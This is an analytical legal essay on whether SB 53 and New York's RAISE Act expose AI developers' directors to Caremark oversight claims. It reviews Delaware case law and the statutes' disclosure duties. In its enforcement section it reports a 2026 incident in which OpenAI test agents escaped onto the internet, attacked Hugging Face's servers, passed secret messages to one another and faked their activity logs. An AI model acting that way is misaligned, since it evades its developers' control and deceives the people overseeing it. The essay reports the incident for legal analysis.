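# Do disclosure-focused frontier AI laws make catastrophic risk a legal-compliance matter for company directors?

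## The directors' oversight duty

The directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings problems to the board, and they must respond to what it shows. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for company disputes. Stockholders usually invoke it after a company has broken the law and lost a lot of money as a result. Two state laws now make the duty relevant to companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, but neither sets a maximum level of risk.

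Suppose a developer subject to both laws publishes every required document on time, and all of them are accurate. Months later, extremists use the developer's model to plan an attack that kills sixty people. The company loses customers and pays large settlements to the families. A stockholder then sues the directors for failing to oversee the company's compliance with AI safety law. The directors answer that the laws required the company to publish documents, and it did. The stockholder replies that legislators passed the laws because of such attacks, and that the board treated a danger to life as a paperwork requirement.

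Whether directors have failed to oversee legal compliance depends partly on the AI statutes and partly on how Delaware judges define a failure of oversight. Their definition is much narrower than the phrase suggests.

### The Caremark test

The current test comes from *Stone v. Ritter*, a 2006 case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard, under which directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to put in place any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. A stockholder can therefore bring a no-system claim or an ignored-warnings claim.

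An AI developer would be open to a no-system claim if nobody ever reported to its board on dangerous capabilities and no committee had the job of asking. A company with competent lawyers can easily avoid this. The system does not have to be a good one. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), among the most recent full statements of the doctrine, collects case law under which directors meet their baseline duty if they try to set up and attend to a reasonable system. The opinion dismissed a suit over a door plug that blew off an airliner in flight.

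An ignored-warnings claim depends on what the courts call red flags. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarizes the Boeing opinion as setting four conditions. The warning must reach the directors. It must signal illegality or impending corporate trauma so clearly that the need to act is evident. The directors must consciously ignore it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that follows. A report that describes a general risk and what management is doing about it does not qualify, and Zurn called such reports yellow flags.

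Suppose that three months before the attack, outside testers had told the board that the model gives usable help with planning mass violence, and the board had moved on to the next item. The directors would have ignored a warning about the very harm that followed. Whether it warned of the right kind of trouble is harder to say, because the precedents are worded differently. One that Zurn quotes refers to signs that the company was "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Another, a 2024 decision about the credit bureau TransUnion, refers to "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". The testers' report could satisfy the wording about trauma, but it could satisfy the TransUnion wording only if some law forbade what the company was doing. Zurn cites both without choosing between them, and she had little need to choose because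 her case concerned an aircraft maker under close federal regulation.

A developer may use AI systems to watch for abuse of its own models. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, so a monitoring system's failure to detect an attack does not by itself expose anyone to liability. But directors who learn that the system is missing abuse and keep relying on it may have ignored a warning about the system itself. In his view, AI does not change the legal standard, but it does change the evidence directors use to prove good faith.

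### Bad faith, and why the charter does not help

Under either kind of claim, the stockholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly disregarded their duty. *Stone*, as quoted in Compliance Week, requires proof that they "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". Carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence, which Zurn notes means something close to recklessness in Delaware company law. A board that studied the risk of an attack and badly misjudged it has not acted in bad faith, and a board that studied it lazily probably has not either.

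The bar is so high because of how Delaware classifies directors' two duties, care and loyalty. *The Convergence of Good Faith and Oversight* quotes the passage of *Stone* in which the court declined to make good faith an independent duty on the same footing as those two. The court treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty.

That classification affects whether directors can be made to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a company's charter to exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and large companies commonly include such a clause. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. As Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* observes, directors protected from claims of carelessness therefore remain exposed to claims of sustained or systematic oversight failure. To get past the charter clause, however,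 plaintiffs must prove that directors consciously disregarded their duty, which is the hardest part of the claim to prove.

### How the suit works, and where it usually ends

A Caremark claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A stockholder who brings one files a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. Any money recovered goes to the company. The $237.5 million settlement of an earlier suit over the crashes of two Boeing airliners went to Boeing. The families of the sixty dead in the example would get nothing from the stockholder's suit and would have to bring their own suit against the developer.

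The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, including the board's own members. Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 23.1, a stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore either ask the board to bring the claim or explain, with particular facts, why asking would be futile. The stockholder usually argues that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability and so cannot judge the request impartially. The judge assesses this argument for each claim and each director, before the plaintiff has any right to question witnesses or demand emails.

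The plaintiff, as a stockholder, does have a right to inspect certain company records under Section 220 of the corporation statute. Debevoise notes that the 2025 amendments made formal board materials especially important in these inspections. In practice, the plaintiff has to find evidence of bad faith in minutes and slide decks that lawyers often review with this kind of suit in mind. Diligent reporting gives the plaintiff more to quote, but it also weakens the claim if it shows that management was working on the problem. The Boeing plaintiffs filled 95 pages with alleged red flags from the board's own reports, and Zurn saw a danger in treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

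Most *Caremark* claims end at the pleading stage. William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff might hope to win, as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes in its discussion of the Boeing ruling. Yim, Cohen and Weiden write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that courts historically "almost always dismissed" such claims at this stage, mainly because plaintiffs could not establish bad faith, but they give no dismissal rate. They also report that more claims have survived in recent years. They read the Boeing decision as a return to stricter treatment of these claims, though they concede that its facts were unusually favourable to the directors.

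Courts have let some oversight claims proceed. Bonadurer describes a September 2025 ruling that allowed most of a claim against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, over its compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules. Yim and colleagues discuss a case from the same year about Regions Bank, in which the judge let a claim proceed because the board had apparently put off ending illegal practices for a year and a half while it looked for other revenue. In both cases, a definite body of law applied to the company. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) covers an example less tied to regulation, in which the directors of eXp World Holdings allegedly failed to respond to red flags of sexual misconduct at work.

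A Caremark claim that survives a motion to dismiss only moves to the next stage of litigation. The July 2025 trial of Meta stockholders' $8 billion claim was perhaps the first Caremark trial to involve a director of a public company, according to Yehonatan Shiman's post in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* archive.

### Breaking the law on purpose

Directors also have a duty, easily confused with oversight, not to knowingly cause the company to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. The usual citation is *In re Massey Energy*, a 2011 decision about a coal company. The plaintiffs alleged that its chief executive, who dominated the board, knowingly broke mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. The court found it reasonable to infer that the company's leaders had "made a business out of breaking the law", as a later judge put it.

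Judges and scholars classify *Massey* somewhat differently. Zurn treats it as the extreme end of the Caremark spectrum. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists knowing violation of law and violation of the oversight duty as separate forms of bad faith. His division is more useful here because the plaintiff has to prove different things. An oversight claim requires proof that directors knowingly failed to monitor or respond, while a *Massey* claim can succeed against directors who monitored closely and decided that the violation was worth it.

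Suppose the developer's board learns that a report to a regulator is due but tells management not to file it because the contents are embarrassing. *Massey* would apply, and a strong reporting system would be no defence. It would not matter that the rule came from California or New York, because the directors of a Delaware company are no freer to break another state's statutes than Delaware's. In the original example, however, the company filed everything, so *Massey* applies only if the AI laws required more than filing.

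In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A chief technology officer or head of safety at an AI developer could therefore face a claim alongside the directors.

### Which developers this law governs

The law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, were Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations. Microsoft was incorporated in Washington and xAI in Nevada. Courts applying those states' laws may rely on Delaware decisions but don't have to. Companies sometimes change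 their state of incorporation, so a plaintiff would have to check where the developer was incorporated when the events happened.

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No later ruling is known, though one may exist. The nearest Delaware decision concerns T-Mobile, where the harm came from hackers rather than from anything an AI system did. According to Morris James' *Chancery Holds Plaintiff Fails to Meet Rule 23.1 Pleading Standard*, a stockholder alleged that the directors had pooled customers' data for the German parent's AI projects and so made the data easier to hack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in May 2024, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile’s Win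 in Data Aggregation Lawsuit Affirmed in Delaware* (2025).

Stockholders elsewhere have begun to sue over AI. Alston & Bird (2026) describe a March 2026 derivative suit in a New Jersey federal court that alleges failures of oversight, internal controls and disclosure around the AI strategy of CoreWeave, an AI infrastructure company. In April, a stockholder of Adobe sued its directors and officers in California after copyright holders had accused the company of misusing their work (The D&O Diary, 2026). A later suit accuses Microsoft's board of knowingly allowing copyright infringement in the development of AI products, according to The D&O Diary's summary. None of these suits concerns deaths, weapons or a model out of its developer's control.

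### Five terms and three readings

No court has settled the matter, so the argument has to start from the distinction Delaware judges already draw between legal-compliance risk and business risk. Legal-compliance risk is the risk that the company breaks positive law, which means binding law such as statutes and regulations, as opposed to guidance, industry standards and good practice. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, is voluntary, and Stanford Law School is right to exclude it from positive law however widely companies follow it. Business risk is the risk of loss from lawful activity, and judges leave directors wide discretion over how much of it to take.

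AI developers also speak of misuse risk, the risk that people use a model to cause harm, as the extremists did. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by breaking into another company's computers to finish a task. Knowing which of these a danger comes from doesn't settle whether a court would class it as legal-compliance risk or business risk, which is what the stockholder and the directors in the example dispute.

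There are three plausible ways to class it. The names that follow are labels of convenience, not terms the courts use.

On the **documents-only reading**, directors are exposed to oversight claims only over whether the company writes and publishes the required documents, makes the required reports, and keeps them all accurate. The developer in the example did all of this properly, so its directors would defeat an oversight claim.

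The **own-framework reading** adds only the safety steps that the developer has promised in its frontier AI framework, the document setting out its protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If the example were changed so that the framework promised outside testing before every release and the directors knew that staff had skipped it, the directors would be in legal difficulty that they would not face without the promise.

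On the **safety-risk reading**, the directors' oversight duty covers the catastrophic risk itself, whatever the framework promises. The directors who heard the testers' warning and took no action could then face a claim even if the company had kept all its promises. The stockholder would still have to prove bad faith, and a wider duty does not make a conscious breach easier to prove.

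## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The two statutes mostly require a developer to write and publish documents and to report information. Both also require it to follow its own framework.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill the same year, but the New York State Senate's S8828 (2026), printed in January, replaced it with a text that follows California's closely, often word for word.

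Both laws apply in full only to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have a few of the duties, such as publishing a basic report with each model and reporting serious incidents, but the main penalty provisions name only large developers. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which will exclude few commercial products.

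### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two statutes share a definition. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if what a developer does with a frontier model, from building and storing it to using or releasing it, could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

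- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is a misuse risk, and evading control is a misalignment risk. A crime that a model commits unsupervised can be either. A thief may tell a model to break into a bank's systems and leave it to work alone, or a model may break in on its own because that is the quickest way to finish an unrelated task. The definition covers both kinds of risk, so it does not support the idea that directors must attend to misuse but can leave misalignment to the engineers.

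The list is narrower than it looks and may not cover the extremists' attack in the earlier example. If they used rifles, and the model helped them choose a place and a time, they used none of the listed weapons and humans directed everything. The attack would probably fall outside both statutes, even though it killed sixty people. From here on, the example assumes that the extremists released a nerve agent and that the model gave them expert help in making it.

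Even then, the directors' lawyers could argue that the recipe was already available in published chemistry, because the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A separate section in each statute provides that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a $50 billion fall in a developer's stock would not by itself count as a catastrophe.

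So the definition puts numbers on the harm. For its likelihood there are only two adjectives, "foreseeable" and "material", and neither statute defines them.

### Five kinds of duty

This section sorts the statutes' duties into five kinds by what the developer has to do, because the statutes' own headings do not help much with the directors' question.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
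|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Business and Professions Code § 22757.12(a)–(c) | General Business Law § 1421(1)–(3) |
| Report critical safety incidents and internal-use risk assessments to the state | §§ 22757.12(d), 22757.13(c) | § 1422(2)–(3) |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | § 22757.12(e) | § 1421(4) |
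| Comply with one's own framework | §§ 22757.12(a), 22757.15(a) | §§ 1421(1), 1427(1) |
| Protect employees who report dangers, and route their reports | Labor Code § 1107.1 | None in the act |

A large developer must publish its framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must публish the transparency report no later than the model the report describes. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what it cut, as far as it safely can, and keep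 the full text for five years.

Developers use their own models in-house, sometimes long before release. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, in New York, to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A developer that wants a different reasonable schedule only has to notify California, but it needs the New York office's agreement.

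Critical safety incidents have shorter deadlines. Both statutes define them as any of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

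California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

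The ban on false statements covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk and its management of that risk, with an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework makes the developer's own promises legally binding. Readers can easily miss this duty in SB 53 because the official summary at the head of the bill lists writing, implementing and publishing the framework, but not complying with it. The words "comply with" appear in both the operative section and the penalty section.

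Of the two laws, only California's protects employees who report dangers. It also requires a large developer to share reports made through its anonymous channel with its officers and directors every quarter. No other provision of either statute mentions a developer's directors.

### The ten topics

A framework has to describe the developer's practice on ten topics, which are the same in both states:

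1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds that the developer uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
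5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

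California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic on the list, while New York's RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A paragraph of principles might satisfy California's wording, but New York's seems to require something closer to a procedure, with named tests and people responsible for them.

The difference in wording could matter because both states penalize a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so a vague framework might pass in California and be a violation in New York. No ruling on either phrase is known. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make. A developer active in both states will probably write one framework to New York's standard, and a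 more detailed framework gives it more promises to keep.

### Penalties

Under both statutes, a large developer is liable for the main civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

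Many articles give other penalty figures. New York's bill as first passed capped penalties at $10 million and $30 million, and an earlier draft of SB 53 capped them at $10 million. Anything written about the RAISE Act in 2025 predates the replacement text and needs checking against it.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. But neither statute specifies how to count violations, and a prosecutor might argue that a developer that skips a promised test on five models has broken the law five times.

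Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's act also states that it creates no private right of action, so neither the families nor a stockholder could sue the developer for violating it. The stockholder could still bring a Caremark claim based on the company's alleged violation of the statute.

The sixty deaths would not themselves be a violation, because harm is not one of the four triggers. The developer would have to report them as an incident, and the attorney general would surely ask whether the developer had kept its promises and told the truth.

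### What neither law forbids

Both statutes require a developer to describe its risk thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. They leave the choice of thresholds and the deployment decision to the developer.

Suppose tests show that a new model gives strong help with nerve agents and that its safeguards stop about half the attempts to get it. The developer summarizes those results accurately in its transparency report and releases the model the same afternoon. If the release breaks no commitment in the developer's framework, the developer has complied with both statutes. It may still have breached duties under other law, such as negligence law, which both statutes expressly leave in place.

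Section 1428 of New York's act resembles a licensing rule, because it bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The office can demand more information, but the section gives it no power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can also make rules to implement the act, including extra reporting and publication requirements. A rule that set a maximum level of risk would be hard to defend as implementation, because the act sets no maximum. California has no equivalent rulemaking power for its framework requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final bill dropped the attorney general's rulemaking power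 and left the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature.

A stockholder could argue that the statutes require some minimum of substance. Both define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document announcing that the developer does nothing about biological weapons might not meet that definition, in which case the developer would have failed to publish a framework at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators shortly before the bill became law, supports the opposite reading. It describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. I think the statutory text favors the stockholder, but the argument would achieve little, because even a poor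 protocol can meet the definition.

The stockholder could also cite the legislative findings, in which both legislatures declared that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 53 must also be construed liberally to achieve its purposes. But the sentence about due care states that the legislature intends to create more transparency, and no operative section of either law makes due care a duty. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk.

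### How the risk standard came out

Legislators in both states had considered stronger bills. California's was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the committee, the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to help set auditing standards and issue guidance on preventing "unreasonable risks", and would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model. The law firm ZwillGen also lists annual third-party audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and much larger penalties among the bill's provisions.

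Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their report. In his July 2025 press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, presented the new version as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. The committee lists further cuts made over the summer, including the loss of independent audits that would have started in 2030, a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and a new exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also notes that some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. The committee attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes them more bluntly to lobbying by the tech industry.

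New York's change is easier to trace because the stricter wording was in the RAISE Act itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version first passed, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under the next subdivision, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of the kinds listed above or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

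The rest of the bill followed the same idea. A developer's written safety protocol would have had to describe protections that, if successfully implemented, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", so a protocol with inadequate protections would not have met the definition. The developer would also have had to keep enough detail about its tests for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release.

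S8828 removed the safeguards requirement, the deployment ban, the standard for the protocol and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction. But it made the law stricter in other respects. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, and it made a developer's failure to comply with its own framework an express ground for a penalty.

Under the first version of the RAISE Act, if testers had told the board in the example that the model gave expert help with nerve agents, and the board had let the release go ahead, a stockholder could have pointed to a statute that forbade the release, at least if a court found the risk unreasonable. Under the current version, the stockholder has to find a broken promise, a false statement or a missing report. A judge who read a general duty of safe deployment into the Act would be restoring a provision that New York's legislature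 removed.

California's history supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. SB 1047 was a separate bill, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The legislature may have then settled for a bill the governor would sign without changing its mind about the danger. Still, SB 53 is hard to read as implicitly enacting what the governor had vetoed.

### Auditors

Neither statute requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its risks, and could presumably answer that it rarely does. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their commitments without any systematic way to check them. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

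The audit measures of 2026, including Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, respond to that complaint. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the Illinois measure with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as part of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois among the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

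An audit law's significance for directors depends on what the auditor must assess. If the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, the board gets better evidence of whether the company is keeping promises that already bind it. If the auditor must judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the developer must fix any inadequacies the auditor finds, the law contains a safety standard that SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. A stockholder who cites any of these measures to support the safety-risk reading would need to show that it requires both that judgment and those fixes, since a requirement to be audited wouldn't be enough.

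### Enforcement so far

Both statutes were still law in autumn 2026, and there has been no known repeal or court order blocking either since. The American Enterprise Institute listed both as enacted in October, and in November Ziosi described California as beginning to implement SB 53. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

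New York cannot yet penalize anyone under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California has had a year with SB 53, and the law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out onto the internet and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

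Most of the definition supports Snow. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The provision on deception is harder to reconcile with his answer. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. It also describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the statutory exception is narrower and applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. If the exception doesn't apply, the remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A board would be taking a risk if it treated Snow's answer as settling how the law applies to the next incident.

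Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, whose leadership had opposed that bill, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was describing how little information the state had, not accusing any particular company of a violation.

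The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that Attorney General Rob Bonta, as part of an investigation, had served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" not to perpetrate or enable cyberattacks. The announcement names two other California AI laws, on companion chatbots and chatbot toys, but not SB 53, and otherwise refers generally to the industry's compliance with "California laws." A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not establish that OpenAI broke any law.

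No known suit for penalties under SB 53 has followed. Until there is one, or at least an official finding of a violation, a stockholder who accuses directors of ignoring a breach of SB 53 must establish the breach from the company's own records.

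## The argument that exposure stops at the documents

The developer in the nerve-agent example published and filed everything that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, so its directors would escape oversight liability under those laws if the documents-only reading is right. Their lawyers could argue for it like this:

1. Oversight liability attaches to legal-compliance risk, not to business risk.
2. The two statutes command documents, not safety.
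3. So directors are exposed under these statutes only for failures over the documents.

Delaware judges have long distinguished compliance from business risk. No known ruling has held directors liable for failing to oversee business risk alone, but the judges have declined to rule out such liability. The lawyers' description of the statutes is harder to defend.

### Losses from lawful business

The leading case arose from the 2008 financial crisis, after Citigroup lost enormous sums on assets tied to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, stockholders claimed that the directors had failed to monitor and manage that exposure and had allowed highly risky credit transactions. The stockholders cited signs of trouble in the mortgage and credit markets as red flags. Their claims did not depend on the assets being illegal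 to hold.

Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), No. 3338-CC. Wachtell Lipton's *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection in Dismissing Allegations* quotes him as saying that oversight duties are not meant to make directors liable for "failure to predict the future and to properly evaluate business risk". The only claim to survive concerned a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive, as Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) reports.

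Chandler thought it almost impossible for a judge to tell, after a loss, whether directors had evaluated a risk properly. To rule for the stockholders, he would in effect have had to decide how much mortgage debt a bank should hold. It is much easier for a judge to determine whether a company filed a required report.

Lawyers differ on whether the ruling recognizes any duty to oversee business risk. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), Chandler acknowledged the duty for the first time but made it even harder to enforce than an ordinary Caremark claim. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* summarizes the ruling as rejecting liability for ordinary business risks "in the absence of bad faith", which leaves liability possible where there is bad faith.

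The next important suit added an accusation of wrongdoing. In a complaint quoted by Paul Regan, a law professor at Widener University, Goldman Sachs stockholders said the bank's pay structure encouraged "risky trading practices and over-leveraging". They also claimed that the directors had let the bank act in a "grossly unethical manner", according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2011). Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2011), No. 5215-VCG, because the stockholders had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would be futile.

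*Goldman Sachs* is closer than *Citigroup* to the AI example because its plaintiffs alleged unethical conduct, and the stockholder in the AI example complains partly that the developer did something terrible to other people. The allegation did not help the plaintiffs, because Glasscock wrote, in a sentence that Zurn quotes, that "[l]egal, if risky, actions" within management's discretion are not red flags of unlawful conduct. But he also observed, two years after Chandler decided *Citigroup* in the same court, that the court had "not definitively stated" whether oversight duties extend to business risk, so he did not think Chandler had settled the matter.

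### Losses from other people's crimes

Marriott bought the Starwood hotel chain in 2016 and disclosed two years later that hackers had broken into Starwood's reservation system, which held the personal data of hundreds of millions of guests. In *Firemen's Retirement System v. Sorenson*, decided in October 2021, a stockholder claimed that Marriott's directors had failed to oversee cybersecurity risk. The directors had received updates about parts of Starwood's security that needed improvement. As Zurn notes, the court did not consider those updates red flags, and said a failed attempt to fix a problem generally does not show bad faith.

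Glasscock, again the judge, described *Marriott* at greater length in the next hacking case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). By his account, the *Marriott* court was willing to apply Caremark to cybersecurity, at least hypothetically, because corporate governance has to evolve as legal and regulatory frameworks do. It then looked in the complaint for specific facts showing that the directors had knowingly permitted lawbreaking, and found none. The court concluded that Marriott "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator".

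*Bingle* was about SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs access to customers' systems. According to the complaint, Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates and used it to get into those systems. SolarWinds said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and its share price fell almost 40 percent.

The board's oversight of cybersecurity was poor. The full board did not discuss the subject once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. A committee heard one briefing in February 2019 and tentatively scheduled another discussion for January 2020, but it never took place. The company also used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, though the plaintiffs did not allege that any director knew.

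To show that the company had broken the law, the plaintiffs cited guidance on cybersecurity disclosures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on the point. The SEC guidance, he wrote, indicated what public companies had to disclose but did not "establish positive law with respect to required cybersecurity procedures". The plaintiffs had treated official expectations about disclosing a danger as a legal duty to manage it, and the judge refused to do the same. None of the other three cases offers better support for the documents-only reading.

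Glasscock dismissed the suit because the facts did not show bad faith. The two responsible committees existed and functioned, and their failure to report upwards was at most careless. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), for the reasons he gave.

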